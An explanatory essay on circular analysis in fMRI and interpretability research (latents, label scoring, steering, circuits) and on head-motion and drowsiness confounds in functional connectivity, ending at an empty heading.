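When a researcher searches thousands of units and keeps those with the strongest correlations, many of those correlations are strong partly by luck. If the researcher then measures their strength on the same data, the luck that got the units selected also inflates the result. An analysis is circular, also called double dipping, when a researcher uses the same data to select what to test and to test it, and the selection would bias the result even if there were no effect. Picking voxels because an atlas places them in the amygdala is not circular, since their location in the atlas doesn't depend on the noise in the data.

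Statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s about choosing and testing on the same data, according to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for dealing with the problem. In 1992 Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". It became a scandal in brain imaging in 2009, when two groups of researchers counted how many published studies had done it.

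### A worked example with pure noise

Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 units on each of 20 cases. The units could be voxels measured in people or latents measured on texts. Each case has a score, such as a person's anxiety or a review's star rating, and every unit's measurements are pure noise.

With 20 cases, an unrelated unit has a 0.26% chance of correlating above 0.6 with the score, so about 26 of the 10,000 will. The researcher summarises only those 26, then measures them again on 20 new cases.

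| Summary of the 26 units | Data used to select them | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of their 26 correlations with the score | 0.65 | Usually within 0.05 of zero |
| Correlation of their averaged signal with the score | 0.97 | Usually within 0.23 of zero |

The averaged signal correlates with the score more strongly than the individual units do. The researcher selected units that matched the score, so averaging them keeps that shared match and cancels their unrelated noise. A scatter plot of the averaged signal against the score would show 20 points close to a straight line, with no outliers to arouse suspicion.

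### How it differs from neighbouring errors

Correcting for multiple comparisons limits how often noise passes the threshold, but it doesn't make the correlations that pass accurate. A stricter threshold exaggerates them more. With 10,000 tests and 20 cases, the Bonferroni correction requires a correlation of about 0.83, so pure noise would seldom pass. But if some units truly correlate with the score at 0.5, the few that pass will all have measured correlations above 0.83.

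Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated this with a simulated scan. They made a region of 100 voxels equally active in conditions A and B, and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it in the same data. The second test gave a false positive in 20 of 100 simulations, when it should have done so in 5. At the edges of the region, voxels were more likely to be included if noise had raised their signal in A, so the region as a whole seemed more active in A than in B.

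Overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data, has the same cause as circular analysis. Selecting units amounts to giving each one a weight of one or zero, and a probe's weights are a continuous version of that. Researchers know not to report a probe's accuracy on its own training data, but they can miss the same error when they use the test data to select units before training. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this with brain scans of people who judged either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They picked responsive voxels using all the scanning runs, trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, and did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they picked voxels without using the test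 runs, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task.

Undisclosed flexibility means trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* classes double dipping as a form of it, because researchers may look through a recording, notice where something happens and then test only that stretch. The two overlap, but a circular analysis gives a biased result even when the researcher plans it in advance, runs it once and describes it in full.

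Connectivity researchers also use "circular" in another sense. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* applies it to studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery, whether or not they reuse data, and estimates that more than 3,000 studies have done so in a decade.

### "Voodoo correlations"

The better known of the two 2009 papers, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009), first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". It noted that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between people's brain activity and their personality or feelings. In one study, 13 people's distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with the response of a small region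 to angry speech.

They argued that such values were too high for measurements this imprecise. The reliability of a measure is, roughly, how well it correlates with itself when researchers repeat it on the same people. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A\times\text{reliability}_B}$$

Vul and colleagues drew on earlier studies to take 0.8 as a generous reliability for personality scales and 0.7 for voxels. Even if a trait and a brain region were perfectly related, the expected correlation would be the square root of 0.56, which they gave as 0.74. This ceiling applies to the average result, and individual studies can exceed it by chance. With 12 people and an expected correlation of 0.74, about one study in six would find 0.86 or more. A few values above the ceiling therefore prove little, but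 the literature contained dozens.

To find out where these correlations came from, the researchers collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and emailed each article's authors to ask how they had chosen their voxels. They received replies about 53 articles. In 28 of these (53%), the authors had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, kept the best voxel or all those above a threshold, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. By the researchers' later count, this procedure had produced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74.

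They parodied the method with the stock market. Over ten trading days in late 2008, they correlated the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 financial instruments in New York. The instruments that passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature, and they offered to sell the list for $50.

Circular selection can also create a false difference between groups. In a study of jealousy, the researchers chose a voxel in the insula because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and a voxel in the temporal lobe because its activity correlated with jealousy in women. The insula correlation was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while the temporal correlation was −0.07 in men and 0.88 in women. The selection inflated each correlation only in the group used to choose the voxel, and random data would show a similar apparent sex difference.

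Kriegeskorte and colleagues surveyed more widely, but by reading papers instead of asking their authors. Of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to tell. They didn't conclude that those 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on its circular result, and the distortion may be small.

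### The reply, and what survives it

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the studies in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that a whole-brain search is a single test of which voxels correlate reliably with the trait, and that the correlation reported afterwards only describes the voxels that passed. They also ran a simulation in which noise alone rarely produced large correlations at typical sample sizes. They accepted that the reported correlations were biased upwards, but estimated from Vul and colleagues' survey that the bias was only about 0.12.

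Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, agreed that a properly corrected search is a valid way to find voxels with some correlation. But they showed that researchers had treated the correlations as more than descriptions. A 2005 paper co-written by Lieberman stated that a brain measure explained 74% of the variance in people's awareness of their own bodies, against 16% for a questionnaire, and inferred that brain scans might explain far more of human behaviour than questionnaires do. Their critics had also assumed a sample of 18 people, the average across the survey, but studies that reported correlations of 0.8 by the circular method averaged 12.

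The estimate of 0.12 is the gap between the average circular and the average non-circular correlation. It is a poor measure of the bias because journals mostly publish significant results, which inflates the non-circular correlations too. The only direct measurement available then came from Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford, who reanalysed one dataset using separate data for selection and testing. A correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, so the share of variance explained fell from 66% to 31%.

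Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed with the critics that the correlations were inflated but thought they had blamed the wrong cause. If the true correlation is 0.4 and a study of 20 people requires a p-value below 0.005, only correlations above about 0.6 are significant, and those average 0.69. This happens even if the researcher chose the brain regions in advance, as long as readers attend only to the significant results. In one pair of studies that fits this account, a sample of 14 people gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a repeat with 53 people gave −0.28. Yarkoni's argument doesn't excuse circular selection, but it means that avoiding it is not enough when samples are small.

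The dispute is easier to understand as two separate charges. The first is that the reported correlations were too large, which everyone who replied conceded. The second is that some of the effects did not exist, which is true only where the search itself was also faulty. Vul and colleagues found this fault in several papers, which claimed a false-positive rate of under one in a million per voxel for a threshold that, in simulations, let noise through in nearly every scan. But Vul and colleagues did not think most of the literature had made this mistake. A circular result from a sound search is therefore good evidence that an effect exists but poor evidence of its size.

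### Latents chosen by a contrast

Language-model researchers often look for latents that represent a concept by comparing two sets of texts, such as true and false statements, and keeping the latents whose average activation differs most. If they then report the same difference as evidence that the latents represent truth, the analysis is circular in the same way as the voxel studies. The bias depends mainly on the number of independent texts. With 20 texts it can be very large, and with 10,000 it is negligible.

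The benchmark *CE-Bench* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders using pairs of stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways. For each pair, it records the activation of every latent on both stories and takes the difference. It then picks the latent most likely to capture the contrast and judges the autoencoder by how that latent behaves on the same two stories. Any two stories differ in many respects, so some latent's activation will probably differ sharply between them whatever the autoencoder has learned, and a larger dictionary has more latents to choose from. The benchmark may still rank autoencoders of equal size fairly, because the selection raises all their scores.

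The error behind the false sex difference in the jealousy study can also occur with language models. Suppose a researcher picks the latent that best separates true from false statements in English, then finds that it works less well in French. Some of the gap would appear even if the latent worked equally well in both languages, because it was chosen for its score on the English data. The researcher may mistake this gap for evidence that the model represents truth separately in each language.

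The clearest published failure of latents chosen this way was caused by a confounder, not by circular analysis. To find "reasoning" latents, researchers compare step-by-step answers with direct ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested latents chosen like this in 22 configurations and found that many became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Words such as "Wait" and "But" are common in step-by-step answers. Splitting the data would not have revealed the problem, because a fresh sample of such answers would contain these words too and the contrast would have held up.

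### Labels scored on similar text

Researchers usually have a language model label a latent from the passages that activate it most, and then need to score the label. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o receives a latent's top passages and returns a description and an interpretability score together. This is circular, because the passages that suggested the description are also the evidence for it. *ScopeSAE* compares GPT-4o's annotations with people's, which tests whether GPT-4o applies the scoring rules as a person would, but not whether the description fits any other text. The method probably favours labels that are too narrow or too neat, because a latent may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to many others.

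*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, uses different passages to write and test each label. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure. One model writes the label from 15 passages, ten of them from the strongest activations. A judge then reads the label and 14 other passages, and predicts which activate the latent. Two of the 14 come from the strongest activations, two from a sample weighted by strength, and ten from random text. This is not circular in the strict sense, but both sets come from the same kind of sample, and the score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A judge that always answered "none" would be right about ten of the 14 passages, or 71%, if the random ones don't activate the latent.

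*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how much of such a score a rule can get without using the label. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their labels and scores, tests a label by showing a language model the label and a passage with some tokens marked, then asking whether the marked tokens fit the label. For 500 random latents in GPT-2, the site had cropped 91% of the activating passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838.

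Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code. If the marks in the non-activating passages had instead fallen at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. A cruder rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, regardless of where they fell. The language models showed little sign of using the middle-token shortcut, though only 16 passages per model could have revealed it. So the labels may be good, but a score of 0.838 on this test can't establish that.

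In another of Chen's experiments, a small network trained to predict activations on the stored passages lost 63% of its score when tested on natural text cropped at random. A version trained without labels still reached 83% of the original network's score on held-out stored passages. Holding out passages gave little protection here because they were constructed in the same way as the rest. On the natural text, predictions by a commercial model called Jev correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them, so the labels do contain real information.

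Other designs widen the test. *DECODE* (2026) divides a latent's activating passages into four bands of strength and takes five from each, so that a label must also fit weak activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five new texts that should activate the latent if the label is right, and five that should not. This separates the test from the original passages, but the test is easy to pass, because the first five texts only have to activate the latent more on average than the second five. That could happen up to half the time with a meaningless label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no labels and tests, among other things, whether a judge can spot a passage that doesn't belong among a latent's activating ones.

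### Steering settings chosen on the test questions

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs to push its output towards some behaviour, such as refusing a request. The researcher has to choose a layer and a strength. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) tried on the order of 200 combinations, across 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32. If a researcher reports the best score on the same questions used to choose the settings, that score is circular.

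Suppose that 200 settings change a model's answers to yes-or-no questions at random, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. If the settings were independent, the best one would score about 64% on 100 questions and about 51% on 10,000. Settings with neighbouring layers or strengths tend to give similar answers, so the real bias would be smaller.

Steering researchers seem well aware of this problem. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, notes that choosing the steering strength on test data "would inflate the results", and splits its questions into halves for tuning and testing. However, 12 to 15% of the test questions were also used for tuning. *SteeringSafety* (2025) and *Painless Activation Steering* search for settings using separate validation questions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) chose its settings on 30 invented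 examples unrelated to its two benchmarks, and *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) used ten extra examples and manual judgement. Such small sets may lead to a poor choice of settings, but they don't inflate the final score.

The best evidence on the size of this bias suggests that it can be negligible. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fixed the layer in advance by a simple rule, then checked which layer a search would have picked. With 500 validation examples, the search picked the layer that was best on the test data for one model and one of two layers tied for best for another, so choosing on the test data would have gained nothing. This is reassuring for a choice among a few layers with hundreds of examples, but it doesn't extend to a search over hundreds of settings with 50 questions.

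### Circuits found and scored on the same prompts

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. An algorithm that searches tens of thousands of connections for those that matter on 100 prompts will keep some that matter only on those prompts. Scoring the circuit on the same prompts is circular, because these connections raise its score. This bias should shrink as the number of prompts grows.

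Recent studies often avoid this simple form of circularity. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) used 500 examples to find circuits and 500 others to evaluate them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time, and kept those prompts out of the evaluation. It found that, of two circuits of equal size, the one rated more faithful could still perform worse on the task. In one comparison, among the pairs where this happened, the circuit rated more faithful performed on average 11.75 percentage points worse on held-out prompts. This loss need not come from circularity, since faithfulness to the model and success at the task are different measures.

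*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It used a task in which GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It found circuits on one version of the prompts and scored them on others. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections. On the usual scale, a faithful circuit scores close to 1.

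| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on two-person prompts | Score on prompts with filler | Score on three-person prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person | 0.07 | −0.41 | −0.62 |
| With filler | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Three-person | −0.03 | −0.37 | −0.85 |

Only the filler circuit beat the others on the kind of prompt that produced it, and the three-person circuit came last on three-person prompts. We would not expect this if circuits mainly fitted the prompts that produced them. All the scores are low, though, so these circuits are a weak basis for any general rule. But the two-person circuit's score fell from 0.07 to −0.62 when the prompts named a third person, a larger change than the differences that decide many comparisons between methods.

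### Splitting the data and adjusting for selection

The simplest remedy is sample splitting. The researcher selects units using one part of the data, then measures the effect once using the other part. In fMRI the drawback is moderate. As Vul and colleagues pointed out, using half of each person's scanning runs makes each person's measurement noisier by a factor of about 1.4, but the number of people stays the same. The final test is also a single comparison, so it needs no severe correction. With language models, the drawback is usually smaller still, because new text is easy to obtain.

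The selection and test data must not share any of the units the claim generalises over. Vul and colleagues first recommended splitting each person's runs between the two sets, then acknowledged in their reply that a claim about people in general may require putting different people in each set. For language models, all the examples from one document or template should again go in the same set.

Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully:

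1. Divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Make every choice on the other four, such as latents, layer and strength, using further splits within those four to compare the options.
3. Score the result once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other parts, making all the choices again from scratch, and average the five scores.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues stressed repeating the selection in each round of cross-validation. Choosing latents once on all the data and then cross-validating a probe makes the same error that let their classifier "decode" random numbers. Because each round may select different latents, the average score describes the whole procedure, not any particular set of latents.

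A researcher can also keep all the data together and adjust the test for the selection. In the noise example, an ordinary one-sided test gives a selected unit with a correlation of 0.65 a p-value of about 0.001. But the researcher selected only units with correlations above 0.6, so the fair comparison is with other noise units above 0.6. About 37% of those exceed 0.65, so the adjusted p-value is 0.37. To get below 0.05, the unit would need a correlation of about 0.73. One or two of the 26 noise units would still reach that by chance, so the researcher must also correct for 26 tests. In 2009 Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that methods to model the effect of selection in brain imaging had yet to appear. *Inference conditional on selection* now reviews a substantial literature, but the calculation requires an exact description of how the researcher selected, which someone who looked through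 the top latents until one made sense can't give.

Sometimes a researcher can select by a quantity unrelated to the one under test. For example, picking latents by their total activity on true and false statements, and then testing the difference in activity between the two, introduces almost no bias if there are equal numbers of each. If there are more true statements than false ones, the average for the false ones is noisier. The selection then favours latents whose activity on false statements was high by luck, which biases the test.

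### What held-out prompts can miss

All these methods protect against chance patterns in one sample, but not against a flaw that every sample shares. The circuits in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* came from a task with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Testing on 500 new examples that change only the years can't show whether a circuit compares numbers in general or depends on the words "lasted from".

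More varied tests can expose such flaws. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) checks whether discovery gives the same circuit on resampled data, whether the circuit's score holds up under paraphrases and added distractions, and whether the circuit works on a related task without a new search. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for the most damaging inputs instead of testing typical ones. In most of their scenarios, tiny changes to the text altered which concepts the autoencoder detected while barely affecting the model's activations. An ordinary held-out sample would be unlikely to include such inputs.

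*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes the harder standard of using an interpretation to predict what models will do on unfamiliar kinds of input. Across a population of trained models, certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to unfamiliar inputs, even when causal tests suggested that those patterns worked against the rule.

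## Head movement and other hidden common causes

Even many replications can miss a flaw that every sample shares. In functional connectivity research, the most damaging flaw of this kind was head movement. It alters the signals of many brain regions at once, and children and patients tend to move more than the healthy adults researchers compare them with.

In the late 2000s, several studies reported that short-range connections in the brain start strong in children and weaken with age, while long-range connections start weak and strengthen. Other studies found strong short-range and weak long-range connections in people with autism and other developmental disorders. *When remediating one artifact results in another* (Colaço, 2024) describes how researchers came to doubt both findings after looking closely at head movement.

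Steven Petersen's group at Washington University in St. Louis had published one of the studies of children. In a later study of people aged 7 to 30, team member Nico Dosenbach kept only participants who had hardly moved, and the children's brain activity looked much like the adults'. The Transmitter's *Movement during brain scans may lead to spurious patterns* reports that the group at first looked for any explanation other than movement. When they reanalysed their earlier studies with a new correction for movement, the developmental pattern usually disappeared, and Petersen said that his favorite result of the previous five years was an artifact.

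### The three studies of 2012

Researchers already knew that movement distorts scans of people doing tasks. But according to *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (2016), no one examined movement's effect on functional connectivity for 16 years, until three groups published on it almost simultaneously in early 2012.

Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012), in *The influence of head motion on intrinsic functional connectivity MRI*, sorted 1,000 healthy young adults into ten groups of 100 by how far their heads moved between successive images. The group that moved least averaged 0.027 millimetres, and the group that moved most averaged 0.100. Even after the usual corrections, people who moved more had weaker correlations within two widespread networks, the default mode network (*r* = −0.18) and the frontoparietal control network (*r* = −0.16). They had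 slightly stronger correlations between neighbouring voxels (*r* = 0.09) and between the left and right motor areas (*r* = 0.07).

These effects are small. A correlation of −0.18 means that movement accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. But comparing group averages can reveal a very small difference if it is systematic. The two middle groups averaged 0.044 and 0.048 millimetres of movement, and the map of connectivity differences between them resembled the default mode network. Someone who didn't know how the groups had been formed could easily have taken it for a difference in brain function. Van Dijk and colleagues warned that large samples may be especially vulnerable, because other differences between the groups average out while the difference in movement remains.

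Power and colleagues (2012), in *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks*, found that head movement weakened many long-distance correlations and strengthened many short-distance ones, the pattern researchers had attributed to immature brains. Their participants were children, adolescents and adults with no diagnosis, according to NITRC, an online archive that holds the data.

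In *Impact of in-scanner head motion on multiple measures of functional connectivity*, Satterthwaite, Wolf and colleagues (2012) studied 456 children and adolescents, whose age was closely related to how much they moved. In a subsample where age and movement were unrelated, movement still affected every measure of connectivity the researchers tried, including one based on ICA. After they controlled for movement, age was still associated with stronger connections within networks, but the association was much weaker. So movement had exaggerated the developmental changes, but at least some of them were real.

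Van Dijk and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about a 2007 study from their own laboratory, which had found weaker connectivity in older adults. The older participants had moved more, and adjusting for movement reduced the correlation between age and the strength of one central connection from 0.71 to 0.54. In the original study, the researchers had checked for artefacts by comparing local correlations within the visual system. They found no difference between the age groups and took this as evidence that movement had not caused the result. That inference depended on movement affecting all correlations alike. But movement weakens distant correlations and tends to strengthen local ones, so a check on local correlations could not rule out its effect on distant ones.

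### Why realignment missed the problem

Before 2012, most researchers thought realignment was enough to deal with head movement. Their software shifted and rotated each image to match a reference image, so that a given voxel always covered the same piece of brain. This corrects the signal's position but not its strength.

The scanner excites the brain one slice at a time with radio pulses, and the strength of the signal depends on how long the tissue has had to recover since its last pulse. If the head moves, some tissue passes into a neighbouring slice and receives its next pulse too early or too late. Its signal then rises or falls, and realigning the images does not remove this change.

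Van Dijk and colleagues suspected that blurring explained the opposite effects on near and distant connections. If the head shifts by half a voxel, each voxel records a mixture of two neighbouring pieces of tissue, so adjacent voxels have more in common. The mixture also dilutes any signal that either piece shared with a distant region, which weakens the long-range correlation.

As a second step, researchers usually used regression to estimate how much of each voxel's signal the head's position could predict, then subtracted that part. Bright and Murphy (2013), in *Removing motion and physiological artifacts from intrinsic BOLD fluctuations*, tested how much noise this leaves behind. Ten volunteers lay still in one scan and nodded about every ten seconds in another. The scanner took an extra image 3.3 milliseconds after each pulse, when blood oxygen has had little time to affect the signal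 and most of the variation is noise. After the researchers subtracted 25 standard estimates of movement and bodily noise, the extra images explained additional variation in 26% of brain voxels at rest and 68% with nodding. These percentages are uncertain because the extra images may contain some blood-oxygen signal, but the increase with nodding suggests that regression misses a lot of movement.

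### Framewise displacement and scrubbing

Framewise displacement measures how far the head moves from one image, or frame, to the next. It adds the absolute changes in position along three axes to the absolute changes in rotation about them:

$$\text{FD}_t=|\Delta x_t|+|\Delta y_t|+|\Delta z_t|+50\,\big(|\Delta\alpha_t|+|\Delta\beta_t|+|\Delta\gamma_t|\big)$$

The shifts are in millimetres and the rotations in radians. Multiplying a rotation by 50 gives the distance travelled by a point 50 millimetres from the centre of the head, roughly where the cortex lies. A shift of 0.1 millimetres along one axis and a nod of 0.2 degrees give a framewise displacement of about 0.27 millimetres. Van Dijk and colleagues counted only shifts and combined them differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

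Scrubbing, also called censoring, means discarding the frames that movement has probably corrupted. The version that Power and colleagues introduced leaves out of the correlations any frame with both a large displacement and a sudden change in brightness across the brain. This removed up to a quarter of the data, so Petersen's group began asking children to come back for scans of 15 or 20 minutes instead of the typical five to eight.

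Scrubbing removes more data from people who move more. Randy Buckner, a co-author of the Van Dijk study, told The Transmitter that this could introduce a new bias into comparisons of autistic and other children. The problem is worse when movement is a symptom of the condition. *Considerations for MRI study design and implementation in pediatric and clinical populations* (Greene, Black and Schlaggar, 2015) lists head jerking among the common tics in Tourette syndrome, so a researcher who excludes patients with too few usable frames may end up studying those with the mildest tics. Removing movement can also expose other artefacts, as happened with breathing.

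### What remains after correction

Head movement can still affect brain imaging data after careful processing. *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations* (Kay, Montez and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a large American study of children, head movement accounted for 73% of the variation in signal between children after realignment alone, and 23% after further cleaning. Of 45 traits, 39 correlated with movement. For example, children with a higher body mass index moved more, and children who did better on a reasoning test moved less.

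A trait such as height stays the same during a scan, while movement varies. The researchers used this to test whether movement distorted the link between a trait and connectivity. They divided each child's recording into a stiller half and a more restless half, and computed connectivity in each. If the link between height and connectivity differs between the halves, height can't explain the difference.

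In 7,270 children, movement significantly exaggerated connectivity effects for 19 of the 45 traits and masked them for 17, with some traits in both groups. After the researchers scrubbed the data by discarding frames with a displacement of 0.2 millimetres or more, movement exaggerated effects for only one trait, which is no more than chance would produce. Scrubbing therefore protected well against false findings in these data, but it did not reduce the number of traits with masked effects, so researchers could still miss real ones.

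A finding can also be reproducible because people tend to move by similar amounts each time they are scanned. Van Dijk and colleagues scanned 42 people on two days and found a correlation of 0.57 between how much each person moved on one day and on the other. Taymourtash, Schwartz and colleagues point out in *Measuring the effects of motion corruption in fetal fMRI* (2025) that in earlier comparisons of methods for cleaning adult scans, the less effective methods gave more reproducible results, presumably because they left more movement in the data.

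These problems most threaten claims about differences between people. They don't show that functional networks are an illusion. After Van Dijk and colleagues adjusted for movement, the connectivity of the default mode network was about as consistent between the two days as it had been without the adjustment. *Brain motion networks predict head motion during rest- and task-fMRI* also notes that the frames that contribute most to whole-brain connectivity are almost never the ones that researchers discard for movement.

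### Drowsiness as a cause of both

Movement may itself be partly a sign of something else. Gu, Han and Liu (2019), in *Arousal Contributions to Resting-State fMRI Connectivity and Dynamics*, proposed that changes in arousal, meaning how awake a person is, cause both head movement and changes in connectivity. They had several reasons:

- The signal changes associated with a movement can persist or even peak ten seconds after it ends. A disturbance of the tissue's magnetic state should fade sooner, but the blood's response to neural activity takes about that long.
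- The changes are largest in sensory and motor regions, where changes in arousal also have their largest effect.
- Differences in movement go with differences in connectivity when researchers compare people, but not when they compare sessions of the same person.
- Sleepy people move their heads more.

Gu and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis. The delay has other possible explanations, since people often breathe differently when they move, and breathing also has a slow effect on the signal. The direction of the effect is also a difficulty for the hypothesis. Joliot, Cremona and colleagues (2024), in *Modulate the impact of the drowsiness on the resting state functional connectivity*, found stronger connectivity across the cortex in drowsy students than in alert ones, whereas restless people have weaker long-range connectivity. Part of this discrepancy may arise because Van Dijk and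 colleagues subtracted the brain's average signal before computing correlations.

Drowsiness is a confounder in its own right, whether or not it explains the effects of movement. *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* reports that a third of people who lie in the scanner with their eyes closed enter the lightest stage of sleep within three minutes. *Multimodal state-dependent connectivity analysis of arousal and autonomic centers* measured alertness using simultaneous recordings of electrical brain activity, and found that adjusting for breathing and heart rate reduced but did not remove the effect of drowsiness on connectivity. *Thought contents during rest account for functional connectivity-behavior associations* found that similar alertness was the best predictor that two people would have similar patterns of connectivity.

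The effect of drowsiness also remains after controlling for movement. In *A neural signature of sleep deprivation in the human brain* (2026), a classifier distinguished sleep-deprived people from rested ones by their scans. The sleep-deprived people had moved more, so the researchers excluded the ten who moved most, along with the ten rested people who moved least, to make movement in the two groups comparable. The classifier still had a 90% chance of rating a random sleep-deprived person as more likely to be sleep-deprived than a random rested one.

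Drowsiness may have misled researchers who study medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Several small studies had reported that stimulants such as methylphenidate change the brain's attention networks. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, compared 337 children who had taken a stimulant on the morning of their scan with more than 5,000 who had not. They found no significant difference in the attention networks, although their sample gave them a 95% chance of detecting one. The largest differences were in regions involved in movement, hearing, reward and memory, and the overall pattern of differences correlated at 0.58 with the pattern seen in children who slept longer.

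The study's controls were unusually thorough. Head movement did not explain the result. Children who had a prescription but had skipped their dose that morning showed no significant difference from children without one, and a common allergy drug did not produce the pattern. Five adults scanned with and without methylphenidate showed the same main changes. According to Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, earlier imaging studies had not controlled for sleep.

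### How a shared driver produces a correlation

Movement, breathing and drowsiness all mislead in the same way. Let *X* and *Y* be the signals of two regions that have no influence on each other. Each is the sum of a shared driver *D* and its own noise:

$$X=D+E_X,\qquad Y=D+E_Y$$

Suppose that *D* and the two noise terms are independent and have the same variance, *σ*². *X* and *Y* have only *D* in common, so their covariance is *σ*². Each signal has a variance of 2*σ*², so their correlation is

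$$r_{XY}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}}=0.5$$

Among moments when *D* has the same value, *X* and *Y* vary only because of their separate noise, so their correlation is zero. If the driver accounts for some other share of each signal's variance, the correlation across all moments is the square root of the product of the two shares. Collecting more data does not remove the correlation. It only brings the estimate closer to the true value, which is 0.5 in this example. That is why Petersen warned that the movement artefact persists however many people take part.

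Partial correlation estimates what the correlation between *X* and *Y* would be if a third variable, *Z*, stayed fixed:

$$r_{XY\cdot Z}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

In the example, each signal correlates with the driver at about 0.71. The product of the two correlations is 0.5, so the numerator is zero.

Connectivity researchers can apply the same idea to a whole network, holding all the other regions fixed for each pair. They invert the matrix of covariances between regions to get a matrix *P*, and the partial correlation of regions *i* and *j* is

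$$r_{ij\cdot\text{rest}}=\frac{-P_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}}$$

Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, explain that partial correlation removes many indirect links but gives unstable results, because the calculation fits noise when there are many regions and few time points. With 400 regions and 200 time points, the covariance matrix can't be inverted at all. They penalise large entries in the inverse matrix, *P*, which pushes weak links towards zero. The method can control only for what the researcher has measured, so an unmeasured influence such as drowsiness can still make two regions appear linked.

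### When holding a variable fixed misleads

Partial correlation gives the right answer only if *Z* is a common cause and the researcher has measured it well. The table shows four simple cases. As in the derivation, all independent sources of variation have the same variance.

| What *Z* is | Correlation of *X* and *Y* | With *Z* held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Their common cause, measured exactly | 0.50 | 0 |
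| Their common cause, measured with an equal amount of noise | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A step through which *X* affects *Y* | 0.58 | 0 |
| An effect of both *X* and *Y* | 0 | −0.50 |

The second case resembles head movement. Position estimates are an imperfect measure of what movement does to the signal, so adjusting for them removes only part of the false correlation. The formula also assumes straight-line relationships. If two signals jump whenever the head moves either left or right, adjusting for its left-right position may remove almost none of the false correlation.

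In the third case, *X* does affect *Y*, but the adjustment hides the effect. The correlation falls to zero here as it does in the first case, so the researcher can't tell the two apart from the correlation alone. They have to know from another source whether *Z* causes *X* or results from it.

The last case creates a correlation where none existed. Suppose that ADHD and drowsiness both make children move in the scanner, and are otherwise unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the children who lay still, those with ADHD will tend to be wide awake, because a drowsy child with ADHD would probably have moved too much. They will then be more alert than the remaining children without ADHD, and a difference in connectivity that comes from alertness will look like an effect of ADHD.

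### Surface features of text

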